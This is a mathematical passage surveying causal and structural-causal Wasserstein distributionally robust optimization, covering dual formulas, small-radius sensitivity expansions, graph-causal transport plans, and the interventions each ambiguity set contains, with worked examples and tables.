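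Gao and colleagues give an example that amounts to the first process above with the loss $|X_2-X_1|$. The adversary may move each value by at most $e$ (the case $p=\infty$). At time 2 it pushes the end value $e$ further away from the middle value $x'_1$. At time 1 it does not yet know whether the end value will be $1$ or $-1$, and it gains nothing by moving the middle value, because moving away from one brings it closer to the other. The worst-case loss is therefore $1+e$. The plain adversary knows the end value in advance, so it also moves the middle value away from it and raises the worst-case loss to $1+2e$.

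The one-period steps can still require a lot of computation. The value of continuing from date $t$ depends on both the original history, which determines the nominal distribution of the next value, and the new history, which enters the loss. With five periods and ten possible values for each variable, a table of this function before the last period has $10^4\times10^4=10^8$ entries.

The two-way ball's lack of convexity is less of an obstacle when the loss is fixed. Jiang proves that the one-way and two-way worst cases are equal if the loss and the ground cost are continuous and do not grow too fast, and the space of paths has no isolated points. Bartl and Wiesel give the main idea in a lemma. They start with any one-way causal plan, round each new value down to a multiple of a tiny number $\eta$, and add a number between 0 and $\eta$ that encodes the original value exactly. Each new value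 changes by at most $\eta$, but the new path now determines the original one, so the plan is causal in both directions.

This alteration hardly changes a continuous loss, but a bettor who can read the extra digits gains all the information they contain. The equality therefore does not extend to problems in which the decision maker re-optimises for each distribution, and the two processes above are a counterexample.

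### Finding the best policy

Gao and colleagues study multistage linear problems, such as production planning, in which linear constraints tie each decision to the one before. The nominal distribution is a scenario tree, a finite set of paths that share their early values and then branch. The ambiguity set is a two-way ball around this distribution. For a fixed policy, the worst case splits into one-period steps, provided the value of continuing is lower semicontinuous in the newest observation, meaning that it never jumps up at a limit point.

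Optimising the policy is harder because a backward calculation would choose the best decision for each pair of original and new histories, but the decision maker sees only the new one. The calculation therefore gives only a lower bound in general. Gao and colleagues make this bound exact by assuming that the nominal values at different stages are independent. The original history then gives no information about the next value, so decisions need not depend on that history. Gao and colleagues also assume that every sequence of feasible decisions can be continued and that the later costs have a finite lower bound.

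Under these assumptions, the best policy solves a one-period robust problem at each stage and is also defined for paths that are not in the tree. For $p=\infty$, this holds for a ball of given radius. For finite $p$, it holds if the ball is replaced by a fixed penalty $\lambda$ on the distance, because a limit on the total distance across all stages would make the stages' problems depend on each other.

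If only the cost coefficients are uncertain, robustness adds a penalty on the size of the decisions. If only the right-hand sides of the constraints are uncertain and $p=1$, the robust solution is the same as the ordinary one. Independence between stages is a strong assumption, however, because it rules out persistent demand and other processes in which today's value helps predict tomorrow's.

### A price on foresight

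An older dual does not split by period. Han (2023), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with a causality constraint and structural information*, starts from the plain dual and adds a function $\gamma$ of the original and new paths:

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \gamma}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x')-\lambda c(X,x')+\gamma(X,x')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Each $\gamma$ is a sum of terms of the form

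$$h(x'_1,\dots,x'_t)\,\big(g(X)-\mathbb{E}[g(X)\mid X_1,\dots,X_t]\big),$$

where $h$ and $g$ are bounded continuous functions. The second factor is the part of $g(X)$ that the original path has not revealed by date $t$. Under a causal plan the new path up to $t$ cannot anticipate it, so every term has mean zero. Under other plans the mean can be negative, and $\gamma$ then acts as a charge for using the future. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives back the plain dual.

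Han proves that this dual is exact for a bounded, upper semicontinuous loss and a finite, lower semicontinuous ground cost that grows without limit as distance increases. If the paths take values in a compact set, the loss need only be bounded above. Some such bound is necessary, because in an example with an infinite loss the causal worst case is 0 while the dual value is infinite. The dual takes a supremum over whole paths and an infimum over an infinite-dimensional set of functions, which Han approximates with neural networks. The inner maximization is generally not concave, so gradient methods may miss the maximum.

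In another example from Han, the plain and causal worst cases differ greatly. The first value is $-1$, and the second is $1$ with probability 0.2 and $-1$ otherwise. The loss is the first value. The unusual ground cost is 1 if the new first value differs from the original second value and 0 otherwise. The budget is 0.2. A causal adversary has to leave the first value at $-1$, so the worst-case loss is $-1$. A plain adversary can copy the second value into the first at zero transport cost, for a loss of $-0.6$. Han gives this as the plain worst case, but using the budget to change another 0.2 of the probability mass from $-1$ to $1$ raises the loss to $-0.2$.

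The two adversaries do equally well if the loss and the ground cost are both sums of terms that each involve a single date. The best move at date $t$ then depends only on $X_t$, so foresight doesn't help. Han and Jiang both prove this. One of Jiang's examples is the calendar spread, which pays $\max(X_2-K,0)-\max(X_1-K,0)$ for a fixed price $K$. With a ground cost of this kind, the causal constraint doesn't change the spread's worst-case expected value. The constraint can matter only when values at different dates are linked by the loss, as in a bet, or by the ground cost, as in Han's example.

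Han considers such path-by-path worst cases too conservative and proposes admitting only distributions from a chosen family, such as those a given type of neural network can generate. Han calls this structural causal optimal transport. Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) use the same name for their set, but in their work the structure consists of causal equations.

### Continuous time

Jiang also treats paths that evolve continuously. The one-period steps then merge into a differential equation for the value of continuing. If the nominal process is Brownian motion and the ground cost is the squared rate at which the adversary pushes the path, added up over time, the equation has an explicit solution:

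$$U(\lambda)=2\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp\big(\ell(X)/2\lambda\big)\big].$$

Inserting it into the dual gives exactly the dual for a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $\delta^2/2$. For Brownian motion, shifting paths without using future information therefore produces the same worst-case loss as reweighting them. This differs from a finite sample, where reweighting cannot assign probability to points outside the sample.

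### Slopes for small radii

For a small radius, a first-order expansion gives the worst-case loss without solving the dual. Let $p>1$ and $q=p/(p-1)$. For a smooth loss, the plain worst case is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X)]+\delta\Big(\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_P\big|\partial_t\ell(X)\big|^q\Big)^{1/q}+o(\delta),$$

where $\partial_t\ell$ is the derivative in the value at date $t$ and $o(\delta)$ is an error that vanishes faster than $\delta$. The slope is thus the norm of the gradient. For the two-way causal ball, Bartl and Wiesel prove that each derivative is first averaged given the information available at its date:

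$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X)]+\delta\Big(\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_P\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\partial_t\ell(X)\mid X_1,\dots,X_t]\big|^q\Big)^{1/q}+o(\delta).$$

Their theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss whose derivatives grow no faster than the $(p-1)$-th power of the path.

The formula follows from the form of a causal plan. If the adversary adds a small amount $u_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)$ at each date, the expected loss rises by about $\sum_t\mathbb{E}[\partial_t\ell\cdot u_t]$. Since $u_t$ depends only on values up to date $t$, replacing $\partial_t\ell$ by its conditional average given those values does not change this sum. Maximising the sum under the budget gives the norm of the averages.

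When $T=2$ and $p=2$, this is the earlier expansion for a covariate and an outcome. For the trader with loss $xz$, that expansion gives a slope of 1 in the plain ball and 0 in the causal ball.

The same effect appears in a more ordinary learning problem, regression. Suppose $X_2=X_1+U$, where $U$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts $X_2$ by $X_1$. The squared error has derivatives $-2U$ with respect to $X_1$ and $2U$ with respect to $X_2$. A plain adversary uses both and moves the covariate $X_1$ to increase each person's error, but a causal adversary cannot move $X_1$ this way because it cannot infer the error from $X_1$.

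| Squared error with $p=2$ | Plain ball | Causal ball |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2.83 | 2 |
| First-order estimate at radius 0.5 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Exact worst case at radius 0.5 | 2.91 | 2.25 |

Bartl and Wiesel also cover decision makers who re-optimise for each distribution. The slope has the same form, with the derivatives taken at the decisions that are optimal for the nominal distribution. The result requires decisions to be bounded and the loss to be strongly convex in them. For stopping problems, such as choosing when to sell an asset, the optimal stopping rule under the nominal distribution must be unique.

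They leave the min-max problem open, because the usual arguments require the ball to be convex and compact, and over several periods it is neither. However, the answer is often the same to first order. Suppose the learner keeps the nominally optimal rule, the rule is smooth, and the bounds on decisions do not bind. A small move by the adversary at date $t$ changes later decisions, but each of these was optimal given the information at its own date, so the change has no first-order effect on the average loss. The min-max loss therefore has the same slope. This argument does not apply to a plain adversary, which can time its moves to make the later decisions worse.

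### Shifts that persist

The slope also depends on whether the ground cost compares the values of two paths or their increments. Jiang and Obłój (2024), in *Sensitivity of causal distributionally robust optimization*, use increments, $\sum_t|(X_t-X_{t-1})-(X'_t-X'_{t-1})|^p$. A shift that begins at date $t$ and persists then adds to the transport cost only once, instead of at every date from $t$ on. The slope uses the sum $\partial_t\ell+\partial_{t+1}\ell+\dots+\partial_T\ell$ in place of $\partial_t\ell$, still averaged given the values up to date $t$.

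They also derive the slope when the adversary's process must remain a martingale, as in models for pricing financial contracts, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. For $p=2$, the formula then subtracts the conditional average of the same sum at date $t-1$ from the one at date $t$, which leaves only the change due to information that arrives at $t$.

An example is a random walk of ten steps, each $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, where the loss is half the squared final value. If the cost compares values, the slope is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ with or without the causal constraint, because the loss depends only on the final value. If the cost compares increments, the causal constraint changes the slope.

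| Allowed plans, cost on increments | Slope | What the adversary adds to each step |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 10 | A multiple of the final value |
| Causal | 7.42 | A multiple of the current value |
| Two-way causal, martingale preserved | 3.16 | A multiple of the step itself |

The plain adversary knows where each walk will end and pushes it further in that direction from the start. The causal adversary can only create a trend away from zero. If the walk must stay a martingale, trends are impossible and the adversary can only make the steps larger.

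### Second-order terms

First-order estimates become inaccurate as the radius grows, as the regression example shows. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, published in September 2026, derives expansions to any order for the plain distance, and for the adapted distance with two periods. The second-order term is explicit. For an expected loss and $p=2$, let $G$ be the gradient $\nabla\ell$ in the plain case and $(\mathbb{E}[\partial_1\ell\mid X_1],\,\partial_2\ell)$ in the adapted case. Write $\|G\|$ for $(\mathbb{E}|G|^2)^{1/2}$ and $\tau$ for $G/\|G\|$. The worst-case loss is then

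$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\delta\,\|G\|+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\tau^\top(\nabla^2\ell)\,\tau\big]+o(\delta^2).$$

The new term is the curvature of the loss along the steepest direction the adversary is allowed to use. The adversary's best direction changes slightly with the radius, but this affects the worst case only at third order, because the steepest direction already maximises the linear term.

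In the regression, the second-order term adds 0.50 to the plain estimate and 0.25 to the causal one, making both exact. However, the proof does not cover this example because it requires negative curvature in every direction. For an expected loss, this means the loss must be strongly concave, but squared error and most other training losses are convex. The proof also assumes that the gradient $G$ stays away from zero and that no single value has positive probability (in the adapted case, no single value at the first date).

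The last two conditions exclude the trader's problem, where the signal is always 0 and the adapted gradient vanishes. The trader's causal worst case is $\delta^2/2$, which is purely second-order in $\delta$. The formula cannot give this value because, with no steepest direction, the adversary must choose the direction of greatest curvature.

Sauldubois also proves expansions under the martingale constraint and tests the approximations numerically. In the test problem, the first-order estimate is clearly inaccurate once the radius exceeds 0.25, while the second-order estimate remains close. Neural networks used to search for the worst case converge faster when they start from the second-order solution instead of a random one.

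## Transport that respects a causal graph or its equations

A time order lets each variable depend on all earlier ones. A causal graph usually allows fewer dependencies, because not every earlier variable directly causes every later one. Cheridito and Eckstein turn each missing arrow into a restriction on the transport plan. Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) also hold the structural equations fixed.

### Graph-causal plans

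Let $X=(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ be the starting point and $X'$ the destination, numbered so that causes come before effects. A plan is graph-causal if it has the form

$$X'_i=g_i\big(X_i,\;X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\;X'_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\;R_i\big),\qquad i=1,\dots,n,$$

where the $R_i$ are random numbers, independent of one another and of $X$. They belong to the adversary and have nothing to do with the noises of the causal model. The new value of a variable may thus depend on its old value, on the old and new values of its direct causes, and on chance.

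| Graph | What $X'_i$ may depend on, besides chance | Resulting plans |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows in both directions between all variables | Everything | Plain |
| An arrow from every earlier variable to every later one | $X_1,\dots,X_i$ and $X'_1,\dots,X'_{i-1}$ | Causal |
| A chain, $1\to2\to\dots\to n$ | $X_{i-1}$, $X_i$ and $X'_{i-1}$ | Causal with a memory of one step |
| No arrows | $X_i$ | Each variable moves separately |

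A variable's move must be allowed to depend on the new values of its causes. Suppose all the nominal mass is at $(0,0)$, the target has half its mass at $(-1,-1)$ and half at $(1,1)$, and the first variable causes the second. The first variable has to move to $-1$ or $1$ at random, and the second can match it only if its move may depend on the first variable's new value.

A two-way graph-causal plan satisfies the definition in both directions. A distribution is compatible with the graph if structural equations on that graph, with independent noises, can generate it. Given the old and new values of the direct causes of $X_i$, a two-way plan between two compatible distributions transports the old conditional distribution of $X_i$ to the new one and uses no other information. Cheridito and Eckstein's distance is the $p$-th root of the minimum transport cost over these plans. Such a plan always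 exists because the independent plan qualifies.

### Why fewer arrows mean a larger distance

Removing an arrow takes arguments away from one of the functions $g_i$, so fewer transport plans are allowed. The minimum transport cost therefore cannot fall, and the ball of a given radius shrinks or stays the same.

Two fair coins $X_1$ and $X_2$, each worth $1$ or $-1$, determine a payout $X_3$. In the nominal distribution the payout is $10X_1X_2$, so the player wins if the coins agree. In the target it is $10X_2$. Both coins have an arrow to the payout, and the ground cost is the sum of the absolute changes. If there is also an arrow from the first coin to the second, the adversary can turn over the second coin whenever the first shows $-1$. Then $X'_2=X_1X_2$, the payout doesn't have to change, and the mean cost is 1. Without that arrow, the adversary's change to the second coin cannot depend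 on the first. The old and new payouts then match only half the time, whatever the adversary does, and the distance is 10. A ball of radius 5 therefore contains the target only if the graph has the arrow between the coins.

Some quantities, including the treatment effect mentioned at the start, jump under the plain distance but are stable under this finer one. Visentin and Cheridito (2025), in *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, prove a similar result for decisions that may use only the direct causes of the target variables. If the loss is locally Lipschitz in the target and convex in the decision, the lowest expected loss such decisions can achieve is continuous in the graph-causal distance. Under the plain distance it can jump, as the bettor's best earnings did in the last section.

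Cheridito and Eckstein show that if the original equations are Lipschitz, the distance is at most a constant times the total change in the equations and in the noise distributions. Small changes to the model therefore produce small distances. In the model of age and education, with absolute differences as ground cost, the constant in their proof is 2, so raising everyone's age noise by 0.1 gives a bound of 0.2. The actual distance is 0.15, of which 0.05 is the effect on education.

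But it is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Cheridito and Eckstein give an example with three distributions on a chain of three variables. The distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third are 0.585 and 2.24, which sum to 2.825, but the distance from the first to the third is 2.925. In the second distribution, the middle variable reveals the first variable, so transport plans to and from this distribution can carry information that a direct plan can't. Radii therefore can't simply be added. If the true distribution is within 0.585 of the nominal one and future data will be within 2.24 of the truth, a radius of 2.825 may not be enough.

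The counterexample relies on an unusual ground distance, found by adjusting random numbers. On a chain, the inequality holds if the ground cost is a sum of one term per variable. Calculating backwards from the last variable shows that the adversary never gains from remembering more than one step, so the distance equals the two-way causal distance, which satisfies the inequality.

### When no worst case exists

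A worst-case loss is a supremum, so the ambiguity set may not contain a distribution that attains it. The usual proof of attainment takes a sequence of plans whose losses approach the supremum, extracts a limit, and relies on that limit being an allowed plan. This requires the set of allowed plans to be closed, which it may not be when the causal graph has missing arrows.

A switch, a wire and a lamp form a chain. The switch is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the voltage in the wire is 0.1 times the switch, and the lamp takes the sign of the voltage. The loss is 1 if the lamp matches the switch and 0 otherwise, minus the absolute voltage in either case, so the nominal loss is 0.9. If the ground cost is measured in absolute changes and the radius is 0.1, the adversary can lower the voltage to $\pm0.01$, $\pm0.001$ and so on. The lamp still matches the switch, and the loss approaches 1.

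The limit is never reached, because at zero voltage the wire carries no information, and compatibility with the chain then makes the lamp independent of the switch. The two could match with certainty only if both were fixed in the same position, which would have a transport cost of 2.1. Cheridito and Eckstein use a sequence of this kind to show that the set of compatible distributions is not closed.

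The set of graph-causal plans can fail to be closed even when both distributions are fixed. In their second example, the starting and target distributions both consist of a fair coin, a uniform number between 0 and 1, and another fair coin, all independent, again in a chain. The adversary leaves the first coin alone. It moves the middle number up by $1/k$ if the first coin shows 0 and down by $1/k$ if it shows 1, wrapping around at the ends of the interval. It then flips the last coin whenever the middle number went down. Each of these plans is graph-causal in both directions, because the last coin responds only to the old and new values of its direct cause. In the limit as $k$ grows, the middle number doesn't move, but the last coin still flips exactly when the first shows 1. The limiting plan is not graph-causal, because the chain has no arrow from the first coin to the last. If both distributions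 have finitely many points, the set of plans is closed and a minimum-cost plan exists.

A one-way graph-causal plan can produce a distribution that does not fit the graph. Cutting the voltage to exactly zero while leaving the switch and lamp alone is one example. This plan also meets the definition in the reverse direction, so requiring two-way plans would not rule it out. Cheridito and Eckstein exclude such results by defining their distance only between distributions compatible with the graph.

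If all variables are continuous and the loss is continuous and does not grow too fast, the one-way and two-way balls have the same worst-case loss, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the radius. This is because the method from the last section, which encodes information in the extra digits of a number, also works for graphs. If each new value also encodes the variable's old value and its intended new one, the altered plan is graph-causal in both directions and the resulting distribution is compatible with the graph.

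### Keeping the equations fixed

A causal graph specifies which variables depend on which, but not how strongly, so transport that respects the graph can still change the strength of an effect. Suppose age has a slight effect on education, $E:=0.1A+U_E$, with standard normal noises. The adversary can leave age alone and add $0.5A$ to everyone's education. This plan is graph-causal in both directions and has a mean squared cost of 0.25, so the resulting distribution lies in the graph-causal ball of radius 0.5. In that distribution, one standardised unit of age goes with 0.6 units of education instead of 0.1.

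Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) introduce structural causal transport to prevent this. They assume additive noise. Let $U_1,\dots,U_n$ be the noises of the starting point and $U'_1,\dots,U'_n$ those that the same equations assign to the destination. A plan is a structural causal plan if the pairs

$$(U_1,U'_1),\;(U_2,U'_2),\;\dots,\;(U_n,U'_n)$$

are independent of one another. The adversary may change the distribution of each noise, but it must move each noise without regard to the others, and the original equations then turn the new noises into new data. The structural causal ball contains the distributions that such plans reach within the budget.

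Every distribution in this ball has the original slope of 0.1, because the new education noise is independent of the new age. This restriction can greatly reduce the worst-case loss. If the loss is the product $AE$, its nominal mean is 0.1. The graph-causal adversary can raise the mean to at least 0.6 with the plan above, while the structural one can raise it only to 0.26, by widening the spread of ages and shifting the averages of both noises. But if the effect of age on education changed, no structural causal ball, however large, would contain the new distribution.

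The nominal distribution must itself have independent noises, and a raw sample almost never does. If the data consist of one person with noises $(1,\,0.7)$ and another with $(-1,\,0.2)$, a person's age noise determines their education noise. Recombining the noises in every possible way makes them independent. Under the equation $E:=0.5A+U_E$, this gives four equally likely people, with $(A,\,E)$ equal to $(1,\,1.2)$, $(1,\,0.7)$, $(-1,\,0.2)$ and $(-1,\,-0.3)$. With $N$ people and $n$ noises, the nominal distribution has up to $N^n$ points, most of which are not in the data.

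### The four nested sets

Each set of plans contains the one before it, and the balls inherit this order:

$$\text{structural causal}\;\subseteq\;\text{graph-causal}\;\subseteq\;\text{causal}\;\subseteq\;\text{plain}.$$

Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) prove this for a nominal distribution that is compatible with the equations. They write the causal and graph-causal plans in the one-way form, although the distance they cite from Cheridito and Eckstein uses two-way plans. The nesting also holds if every set uses two-way plans. Structural causal plans are automatically two-way because the independence of the pairs does not depend on direction.

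The nesting can fail unless the four balls share the same radius and ground cost. In the model with slope 0.5, raising everyone's age noise by 0.5 has a transport cost of 0.5 in noise space but 0.56 under Euclidean distance on the features, because education rises as well. The shifted distribution is therefore on the edge of the structural causal ball of radius 0.5 under the noise-space cost, but outside the plain Euclidean ball of the same radius.

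The proof of nesting leaves open which restriction does the work. Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) assume that the ground cost is a sum with one term per noise. Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the distributions of the $i$-th noise in two distributions that satisfy the equations. Any plan at all must turn each $P_i$ into $Q_i$, so it costs at least the sum of the cheapest ways of doing so. Moving each noise separately costs exactly that sum:

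$$W_{\text{structural}}(P,Q)^p=\sum_{i=1}^n W_p(P_i,Q_i)^p=W_{\text{plain}}(P,Q)^p.$$

The other two distances lie between these, so all four are equal. Under this assumption, restricting the plans does not change the distance between distributions that satisfy the equations. The structural causal ball is smaller than the plain one only because it leaves out distributions with dependent noises. The structural distance therefore also obeys the triangle inequality here, although the paper claims only that it is a semimetric.

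When the ground cost mixes the noises, restricting the plans can itself raise the minimum transport cost. For example, if the spread of the age noise doubles in the model with slope 0.5, the minimum squared Euclidean cost is 1.25 for structural causal plans and 1.18 for plain plans.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) also propose a relaxed version, in which the adversary may use any plan but pays for dependence between the noises. For a plan $\pi$, let $\pi_\otimes$ be the plan that keeps the joint distribution of each pair $(U_i,U'_i)$ but makes the pairs independent. The relaxed distance is the $p$-th root of

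$$\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(X,X')^p\big]+\varepsilon\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\otimes)\Big\}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a structural causal plan. As $\varepsilon$ goes to infinity, the relaxed distance approaches the structural one, and as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, it approaches the plain one. For every $\varepsilon$, the relaxed ball lies between the structural causal ball and the plain ball, so it includes every distribution in the structural causal ball and may include others.

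To illustrate the penalty's effect, let the noises be two independent fair coins with values $1$ and $-1$, and let the target be two coins that always agree. The structural causal distance to this target is infinite. A plain plan leaves the coins alone when they agree and flips the second one when they don't, at a mean absolute cost of 1. The divergence of this plan is $\log 2\approx0.69$. No plan has a smaller divergence, because the divergence is at least the mutual information between the new noises. The relaxed cost is therefore $1+0.69\,\varepsilon$. With a budget of 2, the adversary can make the coins always agree if $\varepsilon=1$ but not if $\varepsilon=2$.

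The penalty is a difference of two convex functions of the plan. One is $\int\pi\log\pi$ for the whole plan, and the other is the sum of the same expression over the single pairs. The algorithm estimates the structural equations, converts the data to noises, and then alternates two steps:

1. It replaces the sum over pairs by its linear approximation at the current plan.
2. It solves the remaining convex problem, an ordinary transport problem with an entropy term, by Sinkhorn's method, which rescales the plan until the distribution of each noise is right.

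In effect, the next plan is the product of the current pair distributions, weighted by $\exp(-c^p/\varepsilon)$ and rescaled. If the Sinkhorn step is exact, the relaxed objective cannot rise between rounds, but the iteration may settle at a local minimum. The cost table has an entry for every combination of old and new noise values, so with 100 observations on each side it has $10^8$ entries for two noises and $10^{12}$ for three.

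Much of this effort is unnecessary when the transport cost is a sum over noises, as the paper assumes. A plan that starts with independent pairs then keeps them independent in every round, and the problem splits into one small transport problem per noise. For one-dimensional noises, the optimal plan matches old and new values in order of size. The relaxation is more useful when the ground cost mixes the noises, or when the analyst suspects that a hidden common cause makes them dependent and wants to allow some of that dependence while penalizing it.

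The algorithm is also limited to computing the distance between two given distributions, while training requires finding the worst distribution within a given distance. Visentin and Cheridito do not search for a worst case either. They train a generative model in which each variable depends only on its own random input and its direct causes, and they prove that fitting it by maximum likelihood also brings it close to the data in graph-causal distance.

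### Mixtures and the missing dual

The structural causal ball is not convex. In the model of age and education with a noise-space cost and a radius of 0.5, one member of the ball has both noises shifted up by 0.35, and another has both shifted down by 0.35. The noises are independent in each member, but in an equal mixture of the two, people with a high age noise tend to have a high education noise, with a covariance of about 0.125, so the mixture is not in the ball. Mixing two independent-noise distributions keeps the noises independent if the distributions differ in only one noise, but in general it does not. Graph-causal balls are also not convex when arrows are missing, because using a single coin toss to choose between two transport plans creates dependence between variables that the graph does not connect.

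Although the ball is not convex, it still protects against mixtures of its distributions. The expected loss under a mixture is the average of the expected losses under its components, so it can't exceed the worst-case loss over the ball. A worst-case bound that covers two countries, each satisfying the equations, therefore also covers their pooled data, even though the pooled noises are dependent. However, the standard derivation of a dual formula does not work for a non-convex ball. Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) leave strong duality to future work, and the nearest results come from research on independent components without a causal model. Those results are relevant because the structural equations translate the structural causal ball exactly into a ball of noise distributions with independent components.

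Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, give each independent component its own budget. They derive an exact dual when the loss is a sum of functions of single components, or a product of nonnegative ones. If the loss and the transport cost are both sums, requiring independence does not change the worst case for the same budgets. Few training losses have either form in noise space. For example, the squared error of a score that contains two noise variables has a cross term.

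For other losses, Chaouach and colleagues enlarge the set until it is convex. The larger set allows dependent components but still requires the transport plan to respect each component's budget separately. The earlier fair score $3U_E+U_I$ shows how conservative the larger set is. The loss is the square of the score, its nominal value is 10, and each noise has a budget of 0.5 in squared distance.

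| Ambiguity set | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Independent noises, 0.5 for each | 29.1 |
| Any dependence, 0.5 for each | 35.9 |
| Any dependence, 1 in total (plain ball of radius 1) | 40 |

The convex set recovers less than half of the reduction that independence brings. *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2025) turns such duals into problems that standard solvers can handle. These problems may grow exponentially with the number of components, so the paper clusters the data to keep their size manageable.

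*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter approximation for components that all share one unknown distribution. It begins with two draws that are nominally 0 and the loss $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. If the adversary has a squared budget of $\rho$ per draw and must keep the draws independent and identically distributed, the expected loss is the variance of each draw, which is at most $\rho$. An adversary who can make the draws dependent can set one to the negative of the other, which raises the expected loss to $2\rho$.

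To narrow such gaps, Kharitenko and colleagues treat the two draws as part of a longer series of $M$ draws, average the loss over all orders, and solve the plain problem for the whole series, for which strong duality holds. This narrows the gap because only about half of all pairs in a long series can be opposite, while two draws alone can always be. In their example with the loss $-x_1x_2$ and nominal values of $\pm1$, the true worst case is 0 and the bound is at most $(\sqrt\rho+1)^2/(M-1)$. For $\rho=1$ this is 1 with 5 draws and 0.1 with 41. The gap vanishes for every concave loss as $M$ grows, but most training losses are convex. Averaging over orders also requires identical distributions, which the noises of a causal model, such as talent for education and talent for earning, rarely have.

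For a general loss, a learner can still use the dual for the plain ball with a noise-space cost. The dual's value is an upper bound on the structural worst case.

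## Which interventions each ambiguity set contains

An ambiguity set protects a model against an intervention if it contains the distribution that the intervention produces. The set contains that distribution if the transport cost of reaching it is low enough and the distribution satisfies the set's other conditions.

### The price of an intervention

A stronger effect of age on education makes the differences between the sets easier to see. Let

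$$A:=U_A,\qquad E:=2A+U_E,$$

with independent standard normal noises, and let the ground cost be squared distance. Call the mean cost of the cheapest allowed plan from the original population to the one after an intervention the price of that intervention. A ball of radius $\delta$ contains the new population if the price is at most $\delta^2$.

Shifting everyone's age by 1 also raises everyone's education by 2. In feature space each person moves by $(1,2)$, so the transport cost is $1^2+2^2=5$. No transport plan has a lower cost, because every plan must move people by $(1,2)$ on average, and unequal moves with that average have a higher mean squared length. In noise space the intervention changes $U_A$ by 1 and leaves $U_E$ unchanged, so the transport cost is 1. Shifting everyone's education by 1 has no downstream effects, so its transport cost is 1 in both spaces.

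The hard intervention $E:=0$ sets everyone's education to 0 and leaves ages unchanged. Every transport plan has to move all education values to 0, so the transport cost in feature space is the mean of $E^2$, which is $4+1=5$.

In noise space the calculation is less obvious. The original equation assigns to a person with age $s$ and education 0 the noises $(s,-2s)$, so the new population lies on a line in noise space. For any plan, the mean squared move is

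$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-U_A)^2+(-2s-U_E)^2\big]=7-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(U_A-2U_E)\big].$$

If the plan leaves ages unchanged, then $s=U_A$ and the transport cost is $7-2=5$. An unrestricted plan may choose $s$ in response to both noises. Since $U_A-2U_E$ has standard deviation $\sqrt5$ and $s$ has standard deviation 1, $\mathbb{E}[s(U_A-2U_E)]$ can reach $\sqrt5$, when $s=(U_A-2U_E)/\sqrt5$. The transport cost is then $7-2\sqrt5\approx2.53$. This plan produces the right population by assigning higher ages to people with low education noise, which no education policy would do. If the plan has to be causal, with age before education, $s$ cannot depend on $U_E$ and the transport cost returns to 5.

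| Change | Feature-space cost, any plan | Noise-space cost, any plan | Structural causal set, noise-space cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift age by 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift education by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard intervention $A:=0$ | 2.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard intervention $E:=0$ | 5 | 2.53 | Excluded |
| Halved effect, $E:=A+U_E$ | 0.75 | 0.53 | Excluded |

The hard intervention $A:=0$ sets the age noise to 0 and leaves the education noise alone, for a noise-space price of 1. In feature space, bringing ages to 0 costs 1 and narrowing the spread of education from $\sqrt5$ to 1 costs $(\sqrt5-1)^2\approx1.53$. The prices for the halved effect come from the standard formula for two centred normal distributions with $2\times2$ covariance matrices $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$:

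$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma'-2\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\Sigma')+2\sqrt{\det\Sigma\,\det\Sigma'}}.$$

Protecting against a one-unit shift in age requires a squared radius of 5 in feature space. That ball also contains both the hard intervention on education and a shift of education by 2.24, along with every other change whose transport cost is at most 5. In noise space a squared radius of 1 is enough, and the ball then contains neither of those two changes to education. It still contains the population with the halved effect, which has a low transport cost in both spaces.

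### Replaced equations

The structural causal set excludes the hard intervention $E:=0$ at every radius. Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) include a distribution only if the noises computed from it using the original equations are independent. After the intervention, the education noise is $-2A$, which depends entirely on age. Halving the effect of age on education is excluded for the same reason, because the implied education noise, $U_E-A$, also depends on age.

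The intervention $A:=0$ passes because a constant age noise is independent of everything, and so does any hard intervention on a variable without causes. A hard intervention on a variable with causes passes only if those causes no longer vary either. For example, a policy that fixes both age and education at 0 passes, with a noise-space transport cost of 2. An ambiguity set that keeps the equations fixed therefore covers new noise distributions, including shifts, but not new mechanisms.

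Suppose a learner predicts education by $bA$ and trains against the structural causal set with the noise-space cost. The best coefficient is $b=2$ at every radius, because the adversary can increase the education noise, which raises every rule's error by the same amount, but cannot weaken the dependence of education on $A$. If a policy then sets everyone's education to 0, the rule's mean squared error rises from 1 to 4, and training with a different radius would not have prevented this.

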